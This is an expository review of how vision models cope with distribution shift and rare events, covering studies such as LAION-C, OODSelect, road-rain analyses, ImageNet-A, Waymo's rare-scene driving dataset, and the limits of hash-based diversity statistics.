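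It is harder to establish whether the distortions are new to the models. Li, Klein and colleagues offered three kinds of evidence. They easily found LAION images that resembled the older corruptions. LAION-C was also farther from LAION than ImageNet-C was (about 70 versus 40) by a standard measure of distance between sets of images. Finally, models performed worse on LAION-C, although a test can be difficult without containing new distortions. Together, these findings show that the distortions are less familiar than blur, but they do not establish that the distortions are absent from billions of web images.

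The newest systems in the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and developers have since released several generations of models. A good score from a later model would be harder to interpret because the test images have been public since 2025, and they or similar images may have entered its training data, as blurred images entered earlier training sets.

LAION-C is the closest of these tests to a black-swan shift because it uses distortions chosen to be unlikely in training data. However, it covers only one part of the problem. A model shown a boat behind a layer of stickers only has to recognise the boat with less information. At the crossing, the detector has to ignore the convincing pedestrians in the street scene painted on the lorry while still finding the driver in front. The network scored lowest, at 24.6 per cent, on the distortion that adds misleading pictures, but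 the best model's success on the same distortion suggests that the difficulty can be overcome.

### What an average can hide

Effective robustness depends on the trend between models' average accuracy on ordinary test images and their average accuracy on shifted ones. Either average can rise while accuracy on some images falls. The upward trend has still encouraged researchers to think that whatever improves ordinary accuracy will usually help under shift too.

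Suppose a team tests its detector in a new city, with 80 per cent of the images taken in dry weather and 20 per cent in rain. An updated version scores 5 points higher on the dry-weather images and 10 points lower on the rainy ones. Its average rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the update looks more robust even though it performs worse in rain.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing tests for hidden groups like these. For each task, they trained several hundred to several thousand models and recorded which shifted images each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a subset of these images, of a given size, on which models with better ordinary accuracy do worse. They checked each subset on models not used to select it.

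In one task, models learned to judge from chest X-rays whether a patient had any abnormality, and the shifted test used X-rays from a different hospital system. Across all 71,433 test images, the correlation between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on the shifted test was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, or 77 per cent of the test, it was −0.60. The overall correlation was strongly positive only because accuracy varied much more between models on the remaining 23 per cent.

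Camera-trap images showed the same pattern. The correlation between models' ordinary scores and their scores on 6,122 images from a new location was 0.89, but on a subset of 1,000 of those images it was −0.77. Images in the subset often showed animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The others looked more like the training data, such as a bobcat in the centre of the frame in daylight. The models with the best ordinary scores apparently relied on features that work in daylight, which is the same kind of false rule as "yellow means sign". For the crossing, this suggests that a detector could improve on every daytime test while getting worse at dusk.

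Such subsets are easier to find in some tests than in others. In a test of drawn objects, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation contained only about 6 per cent of the images. The search might also select images that have nothing in common except that they produce the desired correlation. To address this, Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with random ones, which kept the positive correlation, and with the images that models most often got wrong, which showed almost no correlation. The subsets are not always easy to describe. In the X-ray task, one group of lung-lining conditions was only modestly more common in the subset (68 per cent) than in the whole test (61 per cent).

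Few product teams would train hundreds of detectors to run this search. With far less work, a team that has labelled its test images by weather and light can compare the old and new versions separately in each condition before installing an update.

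## Evidence from the field and from collections of rare events

Fewer studies test vision models in the field than on web photographs. The field studies show that a model with an excellent laboratory score can fail almost completely at a new site, and that a condition people expect to be harmful, such as rain, may make little difference on average. Few of these studies involved retraining a model on more varied data, so they are better evidence of how much performance drops than of whether more varied data would reduce the drop.

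### From a laboratory to a warehouse

Amazon's automated warehouses use lifts that carry goods between floors on forks, and a prong out of position can disrupt the lift. To detect such faults by camera, engineers normally collect and label images and retrain a model at every site. In *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to label images and train the model only once, in a laboratory. Their system was experimental and was not in production.

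The team trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images to find two parts of a fork. A separate program then measured the spacing between the parts and raised an alarm if it was abnormal. The team tested the detectors on another 1,467 laboratory images, then ran the whole system on 1,089 images from a working warehouse. The laboratory score is mean average precision, which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are correct.

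| Detector | Finding the parts in the laboratory (mean average precision, %) | Correct decisions in the warehouse (%) | False alarms in the warehouse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9 | 63.4 | 36.6 |
| RTMDet | 95.3 | 3.2 | 96.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1 | 93.4 | 6.6 |

The laboratory and warehouse figures measure different things, so the loss isn't simply the difference between them. A slightly misplaced box may count as correct in the laboratory and still make the spacing look abnormal. But the laboratory scores did not indicate that one of the three detectors would raise an alarm at nearly every fork.

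In each row, the correct decisions and false alarms add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that all the forks in the warehouse images were undamaged. If so, a system that never raised an alarm would have scored perfectly, and the test does not measure how many damaged forks each detector would miss.

Liu and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's advantage to its transformer design, since the other two detectors are convolutional. The detectors may also have differed in their pre-training, which the paper doesn't describe, and the comparisons of web-trained models suggest that pre-training could matter as much as design.

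The team tried to make the warehouse images resemble the laboratory ones rather than widen the training data. They chose a frontal view with one fork against a plain wall, and a motion trigger that photographed each fork in the same position. This worked only partly. The warehouse had two lifts side by side, and maintenance work could have endangered a camera on the floor, so they mounted it elsewhere and got two forks in each picture. At another warehouse, wiring blocked the frontal view altogether. They estimated that a model would need over 100,000 images to learn the varied backgrounds there, about 17 times as many as they had used.

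They also suggest declaring a fork faulty only after two alarms, and calculate that this would in theory eliminate false alarms. That seems too optimistic. Grounding DINO raised about 72 false alarms on 20 forks, so some sound forks must already have had two or more. Repeated pictures of one fork in the same light are also likely to produce the same mistake.

A city that installs pedestrian detectors at several crossings could copy what worked by mounting every camera at the same height and angle. This would reduce the shift in images between crossings without new training data, but it would not reduce the shift caused by weather.

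### Rain, light and image quality on the road

*Analysis of the Impact of Rain on Perception in Automated Vehicle Applications* (Brophy, Mullins and colleagues, 2025) measured how much rain affects object detectors on real roads. The study used 2,903 rainy daytime images and 27,365 dry ones from BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 dashboard-camera images. The seven detectors were already trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs in which rain is uncommon.

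Rain had almost no overall effect. The best detector, Faster R-CNN, had an average precision of 0.39 in dry weather and 0.38 in rain. A medium-sized version of another detector, YOLOv8, had 0.311 in dry weather and 0.313 in rain. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the labelled one by at least half.

The average does not show that results differed between large and medium-sized objects. On a stricter score, RTMDet fell from 0.512 to 0.448 for large objects, while the largest YOLOv8 model rose from 0.264 to 0.272 for medium-sized ones. Large objects in a dashboard image are usually the nearest, so the drop for them is a safety concern. Brophy and colleagues found that rain removed detail from the background but not from the objects. They suggest that this may make medium-sized objects stand out, but call the explanation speculative.

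These results don't show that rain is harmless at the crossing. The label "rain" in BDD100K covers light rain, heavy rain, drops on the windscreen and streets that are merely wet, so the average could mask losses in heavy rain. The rainy and dry images also show different streets, and the study excluded night images. An average precision of 0.39 is low, so a detector that does equally well in rain still makes many mistakes. Earlier work cited by Brophy and colleagues also found small losses in rain, of 2 and 5 per cent for two detectors.

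Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the same collection to look for combinations of conditions in which a detector is unreliable. They ran a pretrained detector, YOLOv5, on 8,753 images and recorded where it missed objects. They also had the weather, type of scene, time of day and five measures of image quality, such as brightness and contrast, for each image. An algorithm used about 70 per cent of the images to form ten clusters of similar conditions and learn a rule for each that predicted whether the detector would be reliable.

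Two clusters came out as unreliable. A typical image from one showed a city street on a clear night, with very low brightness and contrast, and a typical image from the other showed a city street on an overcast day. A cluster of snowy city streets by day came out as reliable. A developer who had sorted the images by weather alone would probably have looked for problems in the snowy ones.

"Reliable" is also a generous word here, because Salvi and colleagues estimate a misperception rate of about 23 per cent for the eight clusters they kept. They used these clusters to specify the conditions in which the detector may operate. The specification permits clear, overcast, partly cloudy and snowy weather but doesn't mention rain, apparently because no cluster had a rainy image as its typical example. A list derived from data can therefore omit an ordinary condition, just as a handwritten list can.

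They then used the rules to warn of errors on images the algorithm had not seen. For the hazard they studied most closely, a stopped car ahead, the warnings caught none of the dangerous misses. Knowing the weather and the light helped describe where the detector did badly on average, but was not enough to predict a particular failure.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026) retrained a detector in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, which neither road study did, but they used artificial weather. They made simulated fog, rain, snow and four lighting effects gradually stronger until each detector failed. Faster R-CNN failed at 71.9 per cent of the maximum intensity on average, and the YOLO detectors at about 43 per cent. Training on such images improved robustness, with diminishing returns, but too much of it reduced robustness. Like the slider in CNS-Bench,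 the intensity scale has no physical unit.

### Photographs taken by blind people

Some blind people photograph an object and send the picture to a sighted helper to find out what it is. Earlier robustness tests had no images from this ordinary use of a camera. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) collected 8,900 such photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes and tested 100 classifiers on them.

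Every classifier did worse on these photographs than on ImageNet, by between 15.7 and 42.3 percentage points. The photographs are often badly framed, blurred or rotated, and the loss was about 10 points larger on those with such flaws. But the typical loss on photographs without them was still about 32 points, so most of the loss must come from other differences, perhaps in the objects and their surroundings.

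The ten classifiers trained on extra data had an average effective robustness of 3.7 points on these photographs, while the sixty that used special robustness techniques had 0.1. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' earlier finding that more data helped where most techniques did not. However, when Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari compared flawed photographs with clean ones, the extra-data group's advantage shrank to 0.1 points. The extra data apparently helped with unfamiliar scenes but not with flaws in the photographs.

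Artificial corruptions were a poor substitute for the real flaws. Across 90 of the classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet-C was associated with an increase of only about 0.56 points on the flawed photographs. ImageNet-C is also made from well-composed pictures, so it can't test how classifiers handle an object that is half outside the frame.

Real use is probably even harder than this test. The collection includes a photograph only if at least two of five sighted people mentioned the object in their captions. This rule excludes many of the worst photographs, including those in which nobody could tell what the photographer wanted to know about.

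### Images chosen because a model failed

Unlike the blind photographers, who took their pictures without regard to any classifier, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues selected the images in ImageNet-A by testing them on classifiers (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2021). They started with a large number of photographs from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They discarded every image that either of two versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified correctly, and any for which either version gave the right answer more than 15 per cent confidence. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, which further selection by program and by hand reduced to 80. The finished set has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90 per cent of them correctly.

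They then tried to improve a newly trained ResNet-50.

| Change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.17 |
| Pre-training on Places365, a collection of scenes | 1.56 |
| CutMix, the most effective augmentation | 7.3 |
| Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, with about ten times as many images | 11.41 |
| A redesigned network of similar size, Res2Net | 14.59 |

Training on ten times more data raised accuracy by about 9 points, but nearly nine in ten images were still misclassified. The larger set also had about 21,000 classes instead of 1,000, so the gain came from some mixture of quantity and variety. The most accurate network in the study, a vision transformer, reached 28.2 per cent. These figures are historical and don't indicate how hard the images are for current models.

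Selecting test images because one network fails on them biases any comparison that includes that network. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 1,000 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 400 of the misses are the same. On a test made only of A's misses, A scores zero and B scores 60 per cent. A test made only of B's misses reverses the scores, although the two detectors are equally good. If detector C also misses 1,000 pedestrians but shares 800 of those misses with A, it scores 20 per cent on the first test because its misses overlap more with A's, even though it is as good as B overall.

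The gain from extra data on ImageNet-A is subject to the same bias. ResNet-50 scores near zero on it by construction, so a change that only moved its mistakes to other images could look like progress. Hendrycks and colleagues provide some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. Pre-training on scenes, which was meant to make the network behave differently, didn't raise its score, and networks of other designs also did very badly. The images expose weaknesses that many networks of that period shared, but a fair ranking would need images chosen without using any of the networks being compared, or chosen equally from the failures of all of them.

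This matters when the developers at the crossing replace a detector. If their collection of difficult cases consists of the old detector's mistakes, almost any replacement will look better on it. They should also keep the cases that the old detector handled correctly and check how many of those the new one gets wrong.

### Rare driving scenes

The Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*) contains scenes chosen for how unusual they are, whether or not a model fails on them. It has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, recorded by eight cameras around a car. The scenes include animals and furniture on the road, cyclists losing control, and people in uniform directing traffic.

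Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, already had automatic labels for the objects and movements in its recordings. The team used hand-written rules to search these labels for unusual events, and a language model to search for particular rare objects. In a trial on about 6.4 million miles of driving, this process selected 6,888 miles (0.1 per cent). Human reviewers kept about 30 per cent of those, or roughly 2,000 miles (0.03 per cent of the total).

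The method can miss events that Waymo's software misclassifies. If the software labelled the figures painted on the overturned lorry as real people, a rule might select the scene as one involving pedestrians. If it labelled the lorry as a wall, the rules might not select the scene. The team reports that its scenes are rarer than those in other datasets, but it used Gemini, a language model, to rate their rarity. Gemini also helped to find some of the scenes, so this check is not fully independent.

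The models in the test receive the camera images and plan the car's path for the next five seconds. Human raters scored three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10, deducting 2 points for a fault such as a near-miss and 1 for a lesser one such as needless braking. A model that stays close to a rated path gets that path's score s. Farther away, the score is

s × 0.1^(r − 1)

where r, now greater than 1, is the model's distance from the path divided by the permitted distance. At 40 km/h or more, the permitted sideways distance after five seconds is 1.8 metres. A model 2.34 metres to the side of a 10-point path has r = 1.3 and gets 10 × 0.1^0.3, or about 5 points. The model receives the best result from the three paths, averaged over two moments, and never less than 4. A safe escape that no rater considered can therefore get the same 4 points as a collision.

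The best published entry in the 2025 results, Poutine, scored 7.986, and the other five that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.543 and 7.779. These scores measure how well models match the raters' preferences, so they aren't success rates. The highest-rated path in each scene had at least 6 points, the level the team treats as safe and feasible.

When Xu and colleagues added the collection's training scenes to a baseline model's training data, the model's score on an internal set of similar scenes rose slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more camera views raised it by another 0.08. These small gains aren't surprising, since the training set has only 2,037 segments and the scenes differ greatly from each other.

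The leaderboard is weaker evidence on the effect of combining data sources. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra driving datasets clearly helped entries based on language models, such as Poutine and AutoVLA. But HMVLM, which used only the Waymo scenes, scored 7.736, while AutoVLA, which used two additional datasets, scored 7.556. The entries also differed in how they explained their decisions and in whether they used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

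### Videos of unexpected events

*Black Swan* (2024) tests whether models that process video and text can understand surprising events. It uses 1,655 short clips from YouTube "fail" videos, which show accidents, pranks and other mishaps. The researchers cut each clip into the scene before the surprise, the surprise itself and the aftermath.

In one task, a model gets only the beginning and end of a clip and has to work out what happened in between. In another, it gets the whole clip and has to identify the correct description. Each task has three-option multiple-choice questions and yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed explanation is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The human figures come from an expert who answered 150 questions of each type.

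| | Middle hidden, multiple choice | Middle hidden, yes or no | Whole clip, multiple choice | Whole clip, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90.0 | 85.3 | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 62.4 | 79.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 63.2 | 71.0 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-Video | 55.9 | 59.3 | 69.6 | 55.1 |

The whole-clip results are more relevant to a vision model because no part of the clip is hidden. GPT-4o was still 32 points behind the human on the yes-or-no questions. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and ornaments fly towards a woman. Models accepted the false explanation that he had hit her.

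The researchers also looked separately at the questions that annotators had guessed wrong before seeing the whole clip. With the middle of the clip hidden, GPT-4o answered 57.0 per cent of these correctly, compared with 67.1 per cent of the rest. The models did worse on the events that people found hardest to predict, but this drop was smaller than their overall gap to human performance.

The models in the table are from 2024, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the gap may now be much smaller. The clips are also doubtful examples of black swans in the sense of rare, consequential events that no designer listed. Falls and pranks are hard to predict from the seconds before them, but such events are common, and people have uploaded many videos of them. *Black Swan* assumes that they are scarce in training data and doesn't measure how scarce. The clips come from an older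 public dataset, so some models may have trained on them.

### Separating perception, planning and missing data

When a system with a camera contributes to an accident, the accident alone is not enough evidence to conclude, as people often do, that the training data lacked such a case. Suppose the system at the crossing gives no warning about the driver who climbs out onto the painted lorry. The fault is in perception if the model drew no box around him, but in the decision if it drew one and the warning program ignored him because he wasn't standing on the road.

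A detector can fail to draw a box around a person for reasons other than a gap in its training data. Dirt on the lens may have hidden the person, or the operators may have set the detector to report only high-confidence detections. To blame the training set, investigators would need to know what was in it. They could also add similar images, retrain the model several times and check whether the failure disappears. If the only finding in an accident report is that the vehicle or detector "did not recognise" someone, any of these causes is possible.

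An experiment in *Black Swan* helps separate poor perception from other causes of error. On 150 questions with the middle of the clip hidden, LLaVA-Video answered 58.6 per cent correctly. Its score rose to 65.0 per cent when the researchers gave it human descriptions of the visible parts, so that it no longer depended on its own perception. With human notes on what had changed between the beginning and the end, it reached 68.6 per cent. Poor perception therefore explained part of the difficulty, but nearly a third of the answers were still wrong even with the human notes.

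The Waymo score can't separate failures to detect a hazard from failures to respond to it, because it depends only on the final path. A model that doesn't detect a fallen scooter and one that detects it but swerves too late may both get a low score. More images of scooters might help the first model, while the second may need examples of good driving.

Whether a detector's error causes an accident also depends on how the rest of the system uses the detector. In the stopped-car example from Salvi and colleagues, a tracking program keeps a car on record until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, and a crash follows after five more misses. Their safety calculation leaves out this protection and counts every miss as a crash. Multiplying the misperception rate of 23 per cent by the frequency of stopped cars gives about 0.0005 crashes per frame, or roughly one every three minutes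 at ten frames a second.

If the misses were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would instead be about one in a billion. But misses in successive frames are not independent, so the real risk is between these figures. To estimate it more precisely, a developer would have to count runs of misses in continuous video, which a collection of separate images can't provide.

### After a rare event has been collected

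Once someone has recorded and labelled a rare event, developers can train on it, write a rule for it or stage more examples. A score on a collection of rare events therefore measures performance on known rare events, and it may rise without any improvement on unknown ones.

This happened quickly on the Waymo leaderboard. Waymo released the raters' scores for the 479 validation scenes, and the final stage of Poutine's training used a measure based on them as the reward. This is a legitimate way to learn what raters consider good driving, and the test scenes remained hidden. But the test scenes came from the same search rules and categories as the validation scenes, so success on them is weaker evidence about an event that fits none of the rules.

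Training on some rare events may also give little protection against others. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their ResNet-50 on 80 per cent of ImageNet-A, but its accuracy on the remaining 20 per cent stayed below 2 per cent. By contrast, training on LAION-C's distortions helped a great deal with new images distorted in the same ways. The distortions had a common cause that a network could learn, while the photographs in ImageNet-A were alike mainly in being difficult. Training a detector on pictures of ten overturned lorries might help it recognise another, but it probably won't prepare the detector for a parade float.

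The size of a collection limits how low a failure rate it can establish, even for the kinds of events it contains. By the rule of three, a model that handled all 1,505 Waymo test scenes correctly could still fail in up to about one in 500 such scenes.

Developers can approximate unknown events somewhat better by withholding a whole category from training. They could train on ten of Waymo's eleven types of scene, test on the eleventh, and repeat for each type. People still defined those categories in advance, so a stricter test would use events that developers discovered only after finishing the model. At the crossing, the team could keep a dated copy of each detector and run it on every strange incident the camera records in the following year, before adding any of those images to the training set.

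## How hash statistics measure diversity, and what they miss

Sorting 100,000 frames by weather, light and viewpoint is slow, so developers may prefer a diversity score that a program can compute from the images in a few minutes. Some of these scores use hashes, which are short strings of bits that a program derives from each image. A hash statistic summarises the hashes of a whole dataset, for example by counting the different ones.

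Hashes work well for finding copies, but they are a poor guide to how well a dataset prepares a model for new conditions. A change in conditions can leave an image's hash the same, and the hash can also change completely between images taken under the same conditions.

### From an image to a string of bits

Identical files have the same cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, but changing a single bit produces a completely different one. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) searched public collections of medical images for repeated scans and noted that a small change to a file's metadata or compression is enough to change its hash. A cryptographic hash can therefore find only exact copies. If the camera at the crossing takes two pictures of an empty road a second apart, slight sensor noise gives the files unrelated hashes.

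Images that look similar have similar perceptual hashes. The simplest perceptual hash is the average hash. To compute it, a program converts the image to greyscale, shrinks it to 8 × 8 pixels and calculates the average brightness of those pixels. Each pixel then gives one bit, which is 1 if the pixel is brighter than average and 0 if not, so the hash has 64 bits. The Hamming distance between two images' hashes is the number of positions at which their bits differ. It ranges from 0 for identical hashes to 64 for opposite ones, and averages 32 for random hashes.

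A difference hash compares neighbouring pixels. To compute it, a program shrinks the image to 8 rows of 9 pixels. For each pair of neighbours in a row, it writes 1 if the brightness rises from left to right and 0 if it doesn't. The eight comparisons in each of the eight rows produce a 64-bit hash.

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) used a third method to remove copies from a huge collection of captioned images for training image generators. The program shrinks a grey version of each image to 32 × 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, from very broad to very fine, and calculates how much of each pattern the image contains. The program keeps the numbers for the 64 broadest patterns and writes 1 for each number above their median and 0 for the others. This DCT-based hash describes the general arrangement of light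 and dark but not fine detail, so it hardly changes when somebody saves a photograph at a smaller size or with more compression.

### A change of light and a small movement

One row of a difference hash shows how these methods can mislead. Suppose five neighbouring pixels have the brightness values 40, 60, 55, 90 and 70. The brightness rises, falls, rises and falls, so the bits are 1010. The table shows how changes to the picture affect these bits.

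| Version of the row | Brightness | Bits | Hamming distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40, 60, 55, 90, 70 | 1010 | 0 |
| Darkened | 12, 16, 15, 22, 18 | 1010 | 0 |
| Moved by one pixel | 60, 55, 90, 70, 95 | 0101 | 4 |
| Darkened, with a lamp on the middle pixel | 12, 16, 40, 22, 18 | 1100 | 2 |

Multiplying each value by 0.2 and adding 4 removes most of the picture's light but keeps the values in the same order, so the hash stays the same. Moving the row one pixel to the left drops the first pixel and adds a new one with brightness 95 on the right. This changes every bit of the hash, although four of the five pixels are still in the picture. The average hash of the original row is 00011. It also stays the same when the row is darkened, but the movement changes two of its five bits.

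The row is an extreme case because its brightness goes up and down at every step, and a smoother row would change less. One pixel of the shrunken image corresponds to about 213 pixels in a frame 1,920 pixels across, so shifting the view by one original pixel would barely affect the hash. But if a passing van knocks the camera sideways by a ninth of its view, the detection task is almost the same as before, because the street, weather and people haven't changed. If the light falls by 80 per cent, the task may be much harder.

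A difference hash can still change between day and night. The formula 0.2x + 4 dims the whole image uniformly, as turning down a screen's brightness would. At a real crossing after dark, shadows disappear or fall in new directions, headlights glare on the road, and street lamps brighten some areas but not others. Adding one lamp, as in the last row of the table, changes two of the four bits. Noise also matters more in the dark. The second and third pixels differ by 5 levels in the original but by only 1 after darkening, so a small random error can reverse their order. The hashes of real day and night frames may therefore match or differ, and the distance between them doesn't indicate how much harder the night frame is for a detector.

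### Hashing embeddings

Locality-sensitive hashing starts from an embedding, the list of numbers by which a trained network represents an image. The method gives nearby embeddings the same hash with high probability, and distant ones with low probability. Mordido, Yang and Meinel (2021), in *Evaluating Post-Training Compression in GANs using Locality-Sensitive Hashing*, use a common version. For each bit, a program draws a list of random numbers h, as long as the embedding φ, and one more random number b between 0 and 1. The bit is

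1 if φ · h + b ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

where φ · h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Two similar frames of the crossing have the embeddings (2, 1) and (2.2, 0.9), and a photograph of a beach has (−1, 2). If h is (1, −1) and b is 0.5, the sums are 1.5, 1.8 and −2.5, so the bit is 1 for both frames of the crossing and 0 for the beach. Geometrically, h and b define a line, or a hyperplane when embeddings have more than two numbers, and the bit records which side of it the image is on. Twelve hyperplanes give 12 bits and 2^12 = 4,096 possible hashes. Each hash corresponds to a region of the embedding space, usually called a bucket.

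The number of hyperplanes determines how similar two images must be to share a bucket. If all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/180. At 10 degrees, the probability of a match is about 94 per cent for one bit and 50 per cent for all twelve. At 90 degrees, it falls to 50 per cent for one bit and 1 in 4,096 for all twelve. Two images in the same bucket therefore probably have similar embeddings, but images whose embeddings are only 10 degrees apart have about an even chance of landing in different buckets.

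### Distinct hashes and mean distance

The number of distinct hashes is the simplest hash statistic. Another is the mean Hamming distance over all pairs of images. A set of 10,000 images has nearly 50 million pairs, but a program can compute the mean without comparing them one by one.

Take a single bit, and let p be the share of the N images in which it is 1. There are pN images with a 1 and (1 − p)N with a 0, so p(1 − p)N² pairs differ at this bit. The total number of pairs is N(N − 1)/2. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of pairs that differ, 2p(1 − p) × N/(N − 1). The Hamming distance is the number of differing bits, so the mean distance is the sum of these shares:

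mean distance = N/(N − 1) × the sum, over all bits, of 2p(1 − p)

The formula depends only on how often each bit is 1, not on which bits occur together, so the mean distance doesn't show how many different images a dataset contains. Suppose a dataset has 500 copies of one image and 500 copies of another, whose 64-bit hashes are exact opposites. Each bit is 1 in half of the images, so p is 0.5 for every bit, and the mean distance is 64 × 0.5 × 1,000/999, or about 32. A thousand unrelated images with random hashes also have an expected mean distance of 32, so the measure rates the two datasets as about equally diverse.

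Counting distinct hashes distinguishes the two datasets, because the first has 2 and the second has 1,000. But near-copies can also raise the count. Suppose the camera films one empty street, and ten of the 64 bits are so close to the threshold that passing clouds and sensor noise flip them at random. Those ten bits can produce 2^10 = 1,024 different hashes. The table compares the two statistics for several invented datasets of 1,000 images each.

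| Dataset | Distinct hashes | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| One image, copied 1,000 times | 1 | 0 |
| Two opposite images, 500 copies each | 2 | 32 |
| One street with ten flickering bits | About 640 | 5 |
| Two opposite scenes, each with ten flickering bits | About 790 | 32 |
| Random hashes | 1,000 | 32 |

Using both statistics together doesn't solve the problem. The fourth dataset shows only two scenes, but it has the maximum mean distance and hundreds of distinct hashes. The fifth could be entirely television static. Static has no pattern of light and dark that persists across images, so its hashes are close to random, and a thousand frames of it would score as well as any set of photographs could.

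Under this formula, a rare condition also contributes very little to the mean. One image of an overturned lorry among 10,000 appears in only 1 in 5,000 pairs. Even if its hash were the opposite of all the others, it would raise the mean distance by less than 0.013 bits. Replacing a few hundred daytime frames with frames of a white wall would have a much larger effect. Developers who chose images to increase the mean distance would therefore have almost no reason to look for such an image of a lorry.

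### The share of buckets filled

With locality-sensitive hashing, developers can calculate the fraction of buckets that contain at least one image. This fraction depends heavily on the number of images and the number of buckets, even though it looks like a measure of coverage.

If n images fall independently into B equally likely buckets, a given bucket stays empty with probability (1 − 1/B)^n. This is also the probability that n independent images all lack a condition that appears in one out of B images. The expected share of filled buckets is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/B)^n, or about 99 per cent for 20,000 images and 4,096 buckets.

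| Number of images | 256 buckets | 4,096 buckets | 65,536 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 22% | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 71% | 7% |
| 20,000 | Nearly 100% | 99% | 26% |

All the figures in the table assume that images are distributed uniformly at random across the hash buckets. A developer with 1,000 such images could report an occupancy of 98 per cent or 1.5 per cent, depending on how many hyperplanes they chose. Comparing two datasets therefore requires the same encoder, the same hyperplanes and the same number of images from each.

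Real images are spread unevenly across the buckets, and the statistic is informative because it measures how far they fall short of an even spread. If 20,000 frames from the crossing fill only 10 per cent of 4,096 buckets, the encoder represents most of the frames as variations on a few scenes. But the percentage doesn't identify the missing scenes, or show whether the camera will ever film anything that would fall in the empty buckets.

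### Hash distances as a diversity score for ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks. It works best when the networks make different mistakes, so researchers want to know how different the members are. *Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (Whitaker and Whitley, 2023) studies this by applying perceptual hashes to pictures of what individual neurons respond to, rather than to training images. Each picture starts as random noise, which a program repeatedly adjusts to make one neuron more active.

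Whitaker and Whitley compared two ways of making an ensemble from one parent network with little computation. The Snapshot method keeps training the parent and saves copies along the way. Prune and Tune splits the parent's connections evenly between two child networks, then trains them briefly. For each of 1,024 neurons in the last convolutional layer, the researchers measured the Hamming distance between the hashes of the two members' pictures. They used a slightly modified difference hash that compared each difference in brightness with the average difference.

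| Hash | Snapshot: mean distance | Prune and Tune: mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30.85 ± 0.27 | 31.16 ± 0.28 |
| DCT-based | 30.77 ± 0.25 | 31.19 ± 0.25 |
| Difference | 31.55 ± 0.28 | 31.60 ± 0.27 |
| Wavelet | 30.94 ± 0.28 | 31.17 ± 0.27 |

The wavelet hash works like the DCT-based one but uses a different set of patterns. Whitaker and Whitley conclude that Prune and Tune produces significantly more diverse representations, and Whitaker (2023), in *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles*, draws the same conclusion from the hash distances. The distances consistently favor Prune and Tune, but only by 0.05 to 0.42 bits out of 64. The margins of error overlap for all four hashes, so some of the gaps could easily be due to chance.

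All eight means are also close to 32, the value for random hashes. By this measure, the pictures from either pair of networks are almost unrelated. Yet the networks have a common parent, and when Whitaker and Whitley looked at a sample of the pictures, those from the Snapshot networks appeared much more like the parent's. With means this close to 32, the scores can barely reflect a difference that people can see. The mean for a dataset of varied photographs could also be so close to 32 that adding a new kind of weather would hardly change it.

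The experiment also did not test whether a larger hash distance makes an ensemble more accurate, on ordinary images or under a shift. It used the distance only to describe the networks.

### Bucket-based recall for generated images

Mordido and colleagues studied image generators that had finished training. They wanted to know what is lost when developers compress a generator by storing its internal numbers with fewer bits. A compressed generator might produce poor images, or it might produce good images of only a few kinds. To separate these two failures, the researchers hashed the embeddings of real and generated images with the same hyperplanes and computed two figures:

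precision = the share of generated images whose bucket also contains a real image

recall = the share of real images whose bucket also contains a generated image

A generator with low precision makes images unlike real ones, and one with low recall fails to make some kinds of real images. With heavy compression, the generators kept most of their precision but lost much of their recall, so individual images still looked realistic but they were less varied.

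Hashing is faster than other ways of computing precision and recall, which measure the distance from each new image to every reference image. With hashing, a program computes a dozen or so bits for each new image and looks up one bucket, however many reference images there are. Mordido and colleagues also point out that an odd, distorted image is likely to end up alone in its bucket, where it has little effect on the result.

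Recall can be high even when the generator produces very few images. If the real set contains 600 faces in one bucket, 300 in a second and 100 in a third, a generator that makes one face in each of the first two buckets gets a recall of 90 per cent. Recall also depends on the real images. If none of them shows a face in the dark, a generator's recall is not reduced by its inability to produce one.

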